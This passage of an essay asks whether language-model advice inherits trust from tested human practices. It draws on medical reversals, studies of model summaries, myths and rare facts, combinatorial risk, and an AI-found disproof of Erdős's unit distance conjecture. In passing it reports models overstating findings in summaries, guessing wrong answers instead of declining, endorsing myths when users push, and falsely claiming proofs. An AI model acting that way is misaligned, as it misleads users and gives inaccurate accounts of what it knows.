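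The reversals do show that attentive professionals can keep up a useless practice for a long time. Thigh-length compression stockings are an example. In the late nineteenth century, German doctors noticed that compression bandages made clots near the skin disappear. Stockings had appeared by the 1930s and became common after a trial in 2000. National guidelines recommended them to prevent clots in the deep veins after a stroke, though few trials had tested them in stroke patients. A trial of about 2,500 such patients, published in 2009, found clots in 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings and 10.5 per cent of those who did not. Adverse events occurred in 5 per cent of patients with stockings and 1 per cent of those without. Because nine patients in ten had no clot either way, the stockings would usually have seemed to work to a doctor who prescribed them.

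A defender of the argument can reply that trials also filter practices, and much more reliably than survival does. If a model repeats a practice that a good trial has reaffirmed, its answer has better support than five centuries of survival would provide. But the reason to trust the answer is then the trial, so it matters a great deal whether the model learned the trial's result or the habit that preceded it.

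### What people write down

A training corpus shows how often people wrote about a practice, which may have little to do with how many people followed it or how well it worked for them. Suppose 100,000 families air their bedding every morning, but only ten post about it, once each. Another 50 enthusiasts put copper discs under their mattresses and write 20 posts each. The corpus then has ten posts about airing bedding and 1,000 about the discs. If the discs turn out to be useless and the enthusiasts lose interest, their posts remain online.

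Old medical findings have the same advantage over new ones. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched the open training corpus of one model, OLMo 2, for the titles of Cochrane reviews published since 2000. These reviews pool the evidence from medical studies and are often updated. Older reviews' titles tended to appear more often, presumably because they had had longer to spread. Vladika and colleagues also asked eight models released between 2023 and January 2025 a set of 512 questions on which a later review had changed the verdict. The models gave the old verdict 32 to 41 per cent of the time.

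Vladika and colleagues' numbers only weakly support their conclusion that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge. Each question had three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information), so random guessing would match the old verdict about a third of the time. One model, Llama 3.3, matched the latest verdicts clearly better than the old ones. A safer conclusion is that the models' answers did not reliably reflect the current evidence.

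Text is also incomplete. Scott's work, as The Scholar's Stage summarises it, is largely about knowledge that people seldom put into words and that looks purposeless to an outsider. A busy writer copying out a recipe would probably cut any step that looked purposeless. Even when writers include every step, the reason they give may be wrong in a way that matters. The Kantu, rice farmers in Indonesian Borneo, choose garden plots by bird omens. Henrich, following the anthropologist Michael Dove, suggests that the omens effectively scatter the plots at random. Without them, farmers would crowd onto land where a neighbour had just done well, or land that had just flooded, in the mistaken belief that another flood there was less likely.

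If Henrich and Dove are right, the custom works because it doesn't depend on the farmers' own judgement. Someone writing it down would probably record that the Kantu believe birds can foretell a good harvest. A reader who knows that birds can't do this has a sensible reason to reject the belief, but will probably reject the custom too and lose its benefit. A model that has become good at rejecting superstitions might advise giving up the custom for the same reason.

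The written record pools far more cases than any one village sees. People complain in print when a recipe fails, and reviewers collect trials from dozens of hospitals. Text can be a better guide than a neighbour's memory for things that people can write down completely, like an oven temperature or a drug dose, but it is a much worse guide to a craft that people learn by hand.

### How faithfully models repeat it

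A model can drop the qualifications from an accurate record when it passes the record on. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for summaries that claimed more than their sources by turning a finding about particular patients into a statement about patients in general, putting a past-tense result in the present tense, or turning a description into a recommendation.

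One diabetes study reported that dulaglutide, taken once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 restated this as the drug being an effective and safe option for such patients, and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

Three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who write summaries for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds that a summary contained a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The Claude models' summaries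 of abstracts, however, were not significantly broader than the originals.

Some of the changes this study counts are mild, such as turning "did not increase" into "does not increase", which will rarely hurt anyone and which scientists do too. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for their successors. Still, the models were given the source text. A model that answers from its weights has to reconstruct the qualifications without it, which seems harder. With an inherited practice, those qualifications may be the very details that the filtering produced, like the two days of standing in the manioc recipe.

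### Popular myths and rare facts

A model can also faithfully repeat errors in the record. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models for "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model learns because people have written them so often. The large models of the time were much less truthful than people on these questions, and the paper suggested that simply making models bigger was unlikely to help. In terms of the four premises, an imitative falsehood is a case where the model reproduces the text faithfully but the text is wrong.

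Models have since become much better at rejecting well-known myths. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on 50 popular beliefs, such as the idea that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 endorsed 8 per cent of them, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22 per cent and GPT-4o 24 per cent. The comparison figures for people, from an earlier study, were 51 and 63 per cent. However, the correct answer to every item was "false", so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. A few of the supposed myths are also debatable, including the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people.

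Those scores overstate how consistent the models were. They endorsed more myths when the user began with "I truly believe". Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage in favour of each myth and then gave it that passage as evidence. Endorsement rose to 65 per cent for Llama 3.3 and 51 per cent for Gemini, but fell to 4 per cent for Llama 4. When the passage argued against the myth, endorsement fell to zero for every model except GPT-4o, where it was 8 per cent. So most of these models could give either the myth or its refutation, and the wording of the prompt affected which one the user got.

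*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite result. The study tested 178 people in Spain and May 2025 versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on 28 statements about autism, and reports error rates of 44.8 per cent for the models and 36.2 per cent for the people. But the paper's statement-by-statement results for people average only about 24 per cent wrong, so it is unclear what the headline figures measure. The paper also suggests that models do worse on the emotional lives of autistic people than on widely debunked medical claims, which is plausible because the debunking is in print, but needs a better test.

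Rare facts are a different problem, because the training text may state them correctly but only a few times. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that a model's accuracy on a factual question rose with the number of relevant documents in its training data. The evidence was correlational and partly causal. The paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data.

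Later work suggests that large models now store most such facts but cannot always produce them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as popular ones, but recall was often more than 25 percentage points lower for the rare facts. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly.

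All these facts came from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour as training material, so the results are weak evidence about a custom recorded on one forgotten web page. They suggest that a user who asks in her own words may miss something the model would have supplied had her question resembled the original text. On harder specialist questions, models often guess. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) found that Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at only 39 per cent. When Grok 4 did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 64 per cent of the time, rather than declining or answering in part. For GPT-5, the figure was 81 per cent.

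Frequency also affects which of two recorded accounts a model gives. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions about obscure facts on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They tested 32 models, many of them from 2026. The best, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions, only one for 45.3 per cent and neither for 2.4 per cent. Models were more likely to give the account that had more documents supporting it, but they were also more likely to give both when more documents supported the rarer one.

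Leaving out the rarer account is not always a loss. If two accounts give different birth dates for the same person, for example, at least one must be wrong. But the pattern Pan and colleagues found could matter for practical advice. If 90 pages give a recipe and three give the same recipe with a warning, the warning is the rarer account, and it may be the only evidence in the text that the recipe went wrong for some people.

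### Whether it fits the person asking

Even if a practice worked, the text recorded it accurately and the model repeats it word for word, the advice can still fail if the user's circumstances differ from those of the people who tried it. Doctors commonly prescribe the antidepressants sertraline and mirtazapine to older adults, and clinical guidelines recommended mirtazapine as a first choice for depression at any age. In a 2011 trial of 326 people with both depression and Alzheimer's disease, neither drug did better than a placebo. Herrera-Perez and colleagues, who list the trial among their reversals, suggest that depression in these patients may have different causes.

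A woman who asks a chatbot what helps depression in her 80-year-old father may get the standard answer, correctly repeated. If she forgets to mention his dementia, nothing in the answer will show that the evidence came from patients unlike him. His own doctor would already know about the dementia.

The Scholar's Stage argues that whole societies now face this problem, because family life and work have changed so much within two or three generations that the conditions a new tradition suited would be gone by the time it formed. That is surely too sweeping, since bread still rises as it did five centuries ago and pests still build up in soil where the same crop is grown repeatedly. The argument is stronger for advice about careers or courtship, where an old custom may have suited conditions that no longer exist.

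When a user describes her situation, the model can adjust its advice, and often it should. But each adjustment moves the answer away from what people actually tried, so an answer that fits her better has also been tested less. An experienced grower who changes a method for a neighbour's balcony has the same problem, but unlike the model, he can come back in August to see how the tomatoes grew.

### How much trust gets through

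Each premise can fail, so the trust shrinks at each step. Suppose a custom is helpful with probability 0.90, as in the better of the two invented cases, the text and the model together preserve the part that matters with probability 0.8, and the user's situation is close enough with probability 0.8. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three conditions hold is about 0.58, or about 0.35 if the custom starts from 0.55. In the remaining cases the advice may still be good, but it has no more claim to trust than any other plausible suggestion.

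The argument therefore supports some advice but gives little support to the rest. It is strongest when failures are quick and visible enough that people drop what doesn't work, and when many of those people have independently written down the whole procedure. The procedure must also depend on things that are the same for the user. Crop rotation in an ordinary garden meets these conditions fairly well. The stockings met hardly any of them, but a model trained on the guidelines of the time could have recommended stockings in exactly the same tone as crop rotation.

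Models' success with popular myths suggests another reason to trust restated advice, one that doesn't depend on customs having survived. When people have tested a claim and published the results widely, a model can repeat those results even if most people believe otherwise. A model's answer about compression stockings today may well be better than the 2008 guidelines, but only because somebody ran a trial and published the results. There are no such published tests of the Kantu's bird omens, and a model that advised a farmer to keep following them would be repeating a custom that most of its training text gives it reason to reject.

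## Does a new combination inherit anything from its tested parts?

No gardener has ever followed the milk-and-coffee schedule, so there are no results to judge it by. But suppose many gardeners have sprayed diluted milk, many others have spread coffee grounds, and neither group lost its tomatoes. The schedule would then deserve more trust than a treatment picked at random from everything a person could do to a plant. How much more depends on whether the two treatments affect each other and on what kind of process combined them.

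### The bee's new dance

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan explains how something new can owe its purpose to history. On her account, a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped the animals that had them leave descendants. She calls pumping blood the heart's direct proper function. Something that appears for the first time has no ancestors, so it seems it can't have a function.

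Her solution starts from traits whose function is to produce a relation. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, explains it with her example of a chameleon, assuming that its colour changes serve as camouflage. The function of the mechanism in its skin is to match whatever the chameleon is sitting on, rather than to produce green or brown in particular. If someone puts the chameleon on a tartan rug, the mechanism has the function of producing tartan, even though no chameleon has ever been tartan before.

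Millikan's main example is the dance of the honeybee. A bee that has found nectar performs a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location, and other bees fly there. If no bee has visited that spot before, the dance may be one that no bee has ever performed. The mechanism that produces dances has several functions, each of which it performs by way of the one before. It produces a dance that corresponds to the location, which sends other bees there, which brings in nectar. The new dance takes on the functions that come after its production, so it has the function of sending bees south-east, say, and of bringing in nectar. Millikan calls these derived proper functions. The dance needs no history of its own because the mechanism that produced it has one. Roloff states explicitly that this is required, and that if the producer has no function, its products have no derived functions either.

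This applies to a language model only if training favoured the model because its answers worked in practice, for instance because people who followed its advice got healthy tomatoes. Favouring likely or pleasing words would not be enough. The model would also have to produce the new answer in roughly the way it produced the earlier successful ones.

Philosophers disagree about whether training does this, mostly in debating whether anything inside a model refers to the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models go through something like learning, but are less sure that it involves the right kind of selection. They consider several possible sources of such selection, including training on human raters' preferences. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises their view, an internal state refers to something only if it has the right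 causal and informational connection to the world and a selection history that gave it the function of carrying that information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is readier to count training as a kind of selection, much as Trask does, though it concedes that mutations in nature are random while training adjusts the weights to reduce error.

Other critics object to what training selects for. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, argues that theories like Millikan's became credible by explaining creatures that evolution shaped to feed and flee, and that they explain much less about systems that developers shaped to produce adequate language. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the first stage of training gives a model representations of which words occur together, and that later stages redirect these representations towards what people believe.

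The critics seem to be right about gardening advice, since nothing in the training depends on whether the advice works in anyone's garden. The case for derived functions is stronger where developers reward a model for answers that a computer can check, as they do with some mathematics and programming, because training then favours correct answers.

But even if a model's advice did have a derived function, that would not be much reason to follow it. A function is what a thing is for, and things often fail to do what they are for. Millikan points out that something with a derived function may be unable to perform it because its producer was working in abnormal conditions. Addiction is an extreme example. Drugs such as nicotine and amphetamines release dopamine directly, which reinforces whatever behaviour led to taking them. Roloff argues that the resulting habits still have derived functions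 because the brain's learning mechanism produced them in close to its usual way, but few people would take that as a reason to trust the habits.

The mechanism behind the new dance has already led bees to nectar in many directions, which gives other bees a better reason to trust it. One more direction is a small change, because the dance varies only in a few respects, such as angle and speed, and bees have already used many combinations of those. A language model can combine almost anything with almost anything else, so its success with one combination is much weaker evidence about the next.

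### Forty-five pairs

Parts that are safe separately may not be safe together, as doctors found with bromide and low-salt diets. The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of parts.

Suppose a chatbot invents a stew with ten ingredients. People have eaten each ingredient safely for centuries, but nobody has ever eaten any two of them together. Ten ingredients make 45 pairs (10 × 9 ÷ 2). If each untried pair has an independent 1 per cent chance of being harmful, then

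chance of at least one harmful pair = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

where m is the number of untried pairs. With 45 of them, the chance is about 36 per cent. A traditional stew with the same ten ingredients has no untried pairs. Everyone who has eaten it has tried all 45 at once, along with the 120 possible trios and every larger group.

The separate testing is still useful because it rules out ten other ways the stew could be harmful. Few real combinations are as new as this one. A new dish usually contains large parts of old ones, and the pairs of ingredients within each part have already been tried together.

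| Ten-ingredient stew | Untried pairs | Chance of at least one harmful pair |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional recipe | 0 | No new risk |
| Traditional nine-ingredient recipe plus one new ingredient | 9 | 9% |
| Two traditional five-ingredient recipes in one pot | 25 | 22% |
| Ten ingredients never eaten together | 45 | 36% |

So a combination can inherit much from its parts, and it inherits more when it has fewer, larger parts. The 1 per cent figure is invented and is surely too high for ordinary food. At 0.1 per cent, the wholly new stew would have only about a 4 per cent chance of containing a harmful pair. For medicines or an organisation's rules, 1 per cent could easily be too low. The calculation also leaves out quantities and the order of the steps, which matter a great deal with manioc, and it counts every interaction as bad, although cooks combine ingredients because some interactions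 are good.

It also takes the traditional recipe's safety for granted, although long use can miss a slow harm like that of badly prepared manioc.

### How new variants fare when people test them

Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, compared small and large changes in contests held over 14 years, in which programmers could copy and alter each other's entries. Performance improved over the course of each contest, mostly through "tweaks", which were small changes to the current best entry. Successful tweaks outnumbered successful "leaps", which departed much further from that entry, by 16 to 1. Leaps also varied much more in performance. According to the University of St Andrews' *No pain, no gain*, most novel solutions failed, but an occasional brilliant one pushed the whole group forward.

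Programmers may have attempted far more tweaks than leaps, so the ratio doesn't mean that a tweak was 16 times as likely to succeed. The greater variation among leaps is more relevant to advice. In a contest, a bad leap does little harm, because everyone can see its score and go on copying the leader. The group therefore benefits from the rare brilliant leap and can ignore the failures. Someone who follows a chatbot's untried diet has one attempt and no score to judge it by, and bears any harm personally.

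Medicine has better figures, though for a very select group of new ideas. *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) pooled 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. Researchers are more likely to publish trials with striking results, so the review used only complete series of trials tracked from the start, published or not. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few did much better. On average, the new treatments reduced each trial's main outcome by about 9 per cent and deaths by about 5 per cent. The results were spread almost symmetrically around no difference, and the success rate had stayed about the same for half a century.

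Researchers had already put years of development and earlier testing into these treatments, and funders had reviewed the plans for each trial, so the near-even split doesn't mean that any new idea has a 50 per cent chance of beating an old one. The split is also partly a result of ethical rules. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, if the earlier evidence had clearly favoured the new treatment, reviewers would have thought it unethical to give half the patients the old one. So the trials mostly tested treatments that were promising but uncertain, and nearly half of those still lost. A combination that a chatbot has just generated has been through none of this screening and would presumably do worse. The review covers less than 1 per cent of all randomised trials, and most of the trials it covers are in cancer, so its findings may not apply as well to other parts of medicine.

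*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Si and colleagues, tested a language model's new ideas. In an earlier study, their system generated about 4,000 rough research ideas per topic, removed the duplicates and ranked the rest. Experts who read only the written proposals judged the model's ideas more novel than those of human researchers. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, and other experts reviewed the results without having to guess how the experiments would turn out.

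After execution, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones on every measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) restates the main figures. Researchers carried out 24 ideas from the model and 19 from people, spending roughly 100 hours on each, and 58 reviewers wrote 181 reviews. The model's average effectiveness score fell from 6.00 to 4.13, while the human average barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and 0.63 for the human ones. The model's lead disappeared, but the study does not show that people had better ideas, because their slightly higher effectiveness score after execution was not a statistically significant difference.

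Part of the fall may come from how the ideas were chosen. If a system generates thousands of ideas and keeps the ones that look best, it will keep some because they look better than they are, and those will disappoint when somebody tries them. The same thing happens to anyone who asks a chatbot for twenty suggestions and follows the most appealing one.

Newer models may produce ideas that hold up better. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) follows up on this work, but it compares the overall range of models' ideas with the range in human papers rather than testing how well the ideas work when carried out.

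### What can stand in for a history

Long use can show whether something works, but some new combinations can be checked faster by proof, simulation or experiment. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A simulation calculates what would happen under a set of equations or rules, and an experiment tests the combination directly, preferably alongside something else for comparison.

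A simulation can run through a thousand winters in an afternoon, but it includes only the interactions its designers put in. If nobody knew that avoiding salt makes bromide more dangerous, a simulated patient who took bromide and avoided salt would stay well. An experiment can reveal an interaction nobody knew about, but only if it is large enough and runs long enough. Suppose the gardener tries the milk-and-coffee schedule on ten plants and none is harmed. The true risk to each plant could still be as high as 26 per cent, because at that rate all ten would escape harm about one time in twenty. To bring that upper limit down to 1 per cent, she would need to try the schedule on about 300 plants and find none harmed.

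A proof is different because true statements don't interact the way ingredients do. Using two true theorems together can't make either of them false, so a mathematician who combines them only has to check that each one applies and that every step follows. A new combination in mathematics can therefore inherit everything from its parts, as a well-known result from May 2026 did.

### The unit distance problem

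In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. The number 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49. By Pythagoras' theorem, a point that is 1 step across and 8 steps up from another is √65 away from it, and so is a point 4 across and 7 up. Counting every direction, a point well inside a large grid has 16 others at that distance. If the grid shrinks until √65 becomes one unit, it has about 8n unit distances. Larger grids can use numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways, and the total grows like

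n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, although extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the exponent would always sink back towards 1. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, was n^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal general-purpose models had disproved the conjecture while being tested on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Any such δ, however small, is enough to disprove the conjecture. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine mathematicians, gives a shorter version of the proof in which δ is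 about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. OpenAI reported that one of the nine, Will Sawin, had since shown that δ could be 0.014.

The proof generalises Erdős's grid. The points of the grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theorists study many larger number systems of this kind, some of which contain a great many numbers of size exactly 1. Adding one of these to another number moves it one unit. The new construction takes a limited region of one such system, which naturally occupies many dimensions, and projects it onto the plane so that the points stay separate and the steps of length one keep their length.

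No single system does much better than Erdős's grid. The proof uses an endless sequence of ever larger systems, in which the number of steps of length one must grow fast enough to make up for the points spreading more thinly. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build sequences that keep this thinning under control. Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had shown how to build them with the extra properties needed to produce many steps of length one. The counting argument that produces the steps resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for another purpose. Other mathematicians had used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres. The new step was applying them to points on a plane.

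Alon and colleagues give several reasons why people had missed this. Most experts believed the conjecture, so they tried to prove it, and few of them knew the relevant number theory. Sawin explains that the obvious way to generalise the grid gives almost the same answer for every number system, so there was no sign that a sequence of them would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and had thought of using larger and larger systems, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how long a series of hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. He guesses, in what he calls wild speculation, that this one would need a fairly short series because so many of the ideas were already in the literature.

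The result is therefore an important recombination. Some signs suggest that others could have combined the same parts. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a system built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, later arrived at the same central construction after 15 rounds of work.

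People believed the proof because they checked it, not because of this history. OpenAI's researchers asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to look for mistakes, and he writes that he was soon convinced. The mathematicians then simplified the argument to only a few pages. Victor Wang notes that its shortness made it easier to check, and that people might have been less willing to go through a longer one. Once they had checked it, its lack of a history no longer mattered. According to Quanta Magazine, people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

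Wood also warns about the times AI systems have wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects it will often be easier for a model to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. Litt observes that the best mathematics by AI working alone has come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This resembles the programming contests, where failures did little harm because everyone could recognise them. A reader who saw only the unit distance proof would think too highly of the model's untested ideas, because the failures were never announced.

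### Where no quick check exists

Suppose a chatbot combines a fasting schedule with two supplements in a way nobody has tried, and the combination raises the yearly risk of a serious illness from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. Researchers would need about 163,000 people on the diet and another 163,000 eating normally to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase within a year at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Someone who tried it at home would soon notice if it made her dizzy, but would learn almost nothing about its effect on her risk of the illness. Checking whether the supplements are known to interact takes a few minutes and is worth doing, but if nobody has ever taken them together, the lack of a warning is very weak evidence that the combination is safe.

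Checking the reasoning doesn't help much either. The chatbot might explain that fasting lowers one hormone and that the first supplement protects against the effects, and every sentence might be correct. But true statements about parts of the body don't prove what will happen in the whole body, because they leave out whatever nobody has measured. Similarly, someone could write a convincing paragraph about how sodium bromide resembles table salt without showing that it is safe to eat.

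Institutions are even harder to test. Suppose the gardener's allotment society asks a chatbot how to share water in summer. It suggests giving each member a turn at the tap and letting members buy and sell their turns. Some groups have used rotas successfully, and others have used tradable rights, so both parts have a record. The society adopts the scheme, and it works well for six wet years. In the seventh year there is a drought. The two richest members buy most of the turns, and the other plots dry out.

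An experiment would have needed several similar societies and a drought. A simulation would have been easier, since the committee could have worked through an imaginary dry summer on paper. The committee would probably have noticed that people might buy up the turns, but it would have been less likely to notice that members who think of water as something they own may stop coming to mend the shared pipes.

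## How much of what models write is already in their training text

Searching the training text is the obvious way to find out whether the gardener's answer restates what many growers have written or combines ideas that nobody had combined before. Computers can search trillions of tokens in seconds, but someone first has to decide what counts as finding the answer. Researchers have compared exact wording, compared meaning, and tried to estimate which documents influenced an answer. These methods can give different results for the same sentence.

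### Counting shared runs of words

The simplest method is to split an output into n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) and look up each one in the training text.

n-gram novelty = runs of length n that are absent from the training text ÷ all runs of length n in the output

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate n-gram novelty, the share of an output's n-word runs that do not appear in the training text, using letters in place of words. If the training text is "hello world" and the output is "lloyd", the two-letter runs "ll" and "lo" appear in the training text but "oy" and "yd" do not, so novelty for n = 2 is one half. For n = 3 it is two thirds, because longer runs are less likely to recur. Longer runs are also less likely to recur in human writing, so a model's novelty figure means little without a figure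 for human writing to compare it with.

In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues tested three small models trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia, and GPT-2, which was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. Each model continued a thousand texts that were left out of its training data, and they compared the results with what a person had written next. Merrill and colleagues later tested the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights, against their full training text of 334 billion tokens. For the human comparison, they used text written after the training text was complete.

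| Share of runs absent from the training text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Two words (McCoy and colleagues, Wikipedia models) | 2–3% | 6% |
| Three words (same study) | 17–22% | 31% |
| Two tokens (Merrill and colleagues, largest Pythia) | 8% | 5% |
| Ten tokens (same study) | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens (same study) | 99% | 100% |

The two studies seem to contradict each other. McCoy and colleagues found that models were less original than people in short runs and more original in runs of more than six words, while Merrill and colleagues found roughly the reverse. Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and larger training sets may explain the difference. Some of the disagreement about short runs probably comes from the sampling method. The figures from McCoy and colleagues in the table come from models restricted to the 40 likeliest next words. When the same models sampled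 from all their predictions, as Pythia did, their short runs were also more original than people's, but the disagreement about long runs remained.

The settings used to generate text can affect how much of it is new more than whether a model or a person wrote it. When the largest Pythia model was set to favour likely words, the share of its ten-token runs that were new fell from 93 to 71 per cent. Larger Pythia models also copied more than smaller ones. Much of what the largest one copied was software licences and standard programming code, including a 64-token stretch of one licence that occurs about 45,000 times in the training text.

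Neither study supports the idea that models mostly paste together sentences from their training text. GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness", and 83 per cent of the sentences from one of the Wikipedia models had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had. But GPT-2 sometimes repeated training passages of more than 1,000 words, so an average is a poor guide to how much of any particular answer is copied. All these models are small and old by today's standards.

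### Copying in ordinary use

For *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) sent 3,696 ordinary requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that people were using in 2024. The requests included a travel post about Rwanda and a tutorial on changing a tyre. None of these companies disclosed its training text, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web pages from before April 2022 instead. They counted a character as reproduced if it belonged to a run of at least 50 characters that appears verbatim in those pages.

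The average share of reproduced text ran from about 7 per cent for Google's Gemini 1.5 to just over 15 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Logs of real conversations with older models gave similar figures. The true shares may be higher, since the models had probably also learned from pages outside the ten terabytes. The share depended heavily on the kind of request. Encyclopedia entries averaged more than 27 per cent, while half of the short stories the models wrote for one forum's prompts contained no reproduced run.

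People reproduced less text than models did. Aerni and colleagues checked three kinds of human writing (short stories, simple explanations and film reviews), and the median share of reproduced text was zero in each. The film reviews still averaged over 7 per cent because a few reviewers had copied extensively. Of the 135 reviews that overlapped with the web pages by at least 80 per cent, 101 repeated older reviews from the same site and 21 repeated reviews from other sites.

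Some of the overlap between what models write and their training text is only stock phrasing. "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is 50 characters long and can be written without memorising a particular page. But memory also contributes. When the models wrote news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events from before their training ended as for later ones, although journalists use the same stock phrases for both.

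The tyre tutorial shows that overlap in wording is a poor guide to whether the advice is new. The model took a sentence about pumping the jack from one website and a sentence about removing the nuts from another, but the procedure it described was standard. Aerni and colleagues also found that telling models to write text that nobody could find online reduced the overlap. The share for Meta's Llama 3.1 models fell from around 16 to around 6 per cent, though the models presumably still described the standard way to change a tyre.

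Word matching can miss advice that a model repeats, and it can count text as repeated when the meaning has changed. Suppose many gardening pages contain the sentence "Never plant tomatoes in the same bed two years in a row." A model that writes "Give your tomatoes fresh ground each spring" repeats the advice but shares no two consecutive words with those pages, so its sentence counts as entirely new. If the model instead writes "Always plant tomatoes in the same bed two years in a row", it gives the opposite advice, yet seven of the original sentence's eight five-word runs still match, and the unchanged part is long enough to count as reproduced under the 50-character rule. Replacing "bed" with "plot" in the original breaks five of the eight runs but leaves the advice the same.

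### Searching by meaning

In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by comparing what texts mean. They use SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose whole training text is public. They split that text into passages of 512 tokens and turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content. For each output, they retrieve the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the output's.

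A slower, more precise program then reranks the passages that the first search found. It cuts the output into pieces, compares each piece with those passages almost word by word, and keeps the best match. The researchers repeated this with pieces of different lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, which could help identify new combinations. In a longer version of the milk-and-coffee schedule, a short piece about milk would match one page and a short piece about coffee grounds would match another, but a piece that covered both would probably have no close match.

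The raw similarity scores are hard to interpret, because the search favours short documents and because some subjects fill far more of the training text than others. Davydov and colleagues therefore divide each score by one from human writing:

calibrated score = similarity of the model's text to its closest training passage ÷ median similarity for comparable human text

A score of 1 means the model's text is about as close to the training text as a person's would be. A higher score means the model's text is closer, and so less new.

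The paper compared tasks using only answers that passed a check for correctness or quality, since nonsense would otherwise count as very original. Solutions to school mathematics problems were closest to the training text. Rewritten passages were further away, and answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were furthest. The paper attributes the mathematics result to there being only a few ways to write out a correct solution. If so, a close match to the training text doesn't mean that the model had seen the problem. A sum with new numbers can look much like thousands of others even if nobody has written down its answer before.

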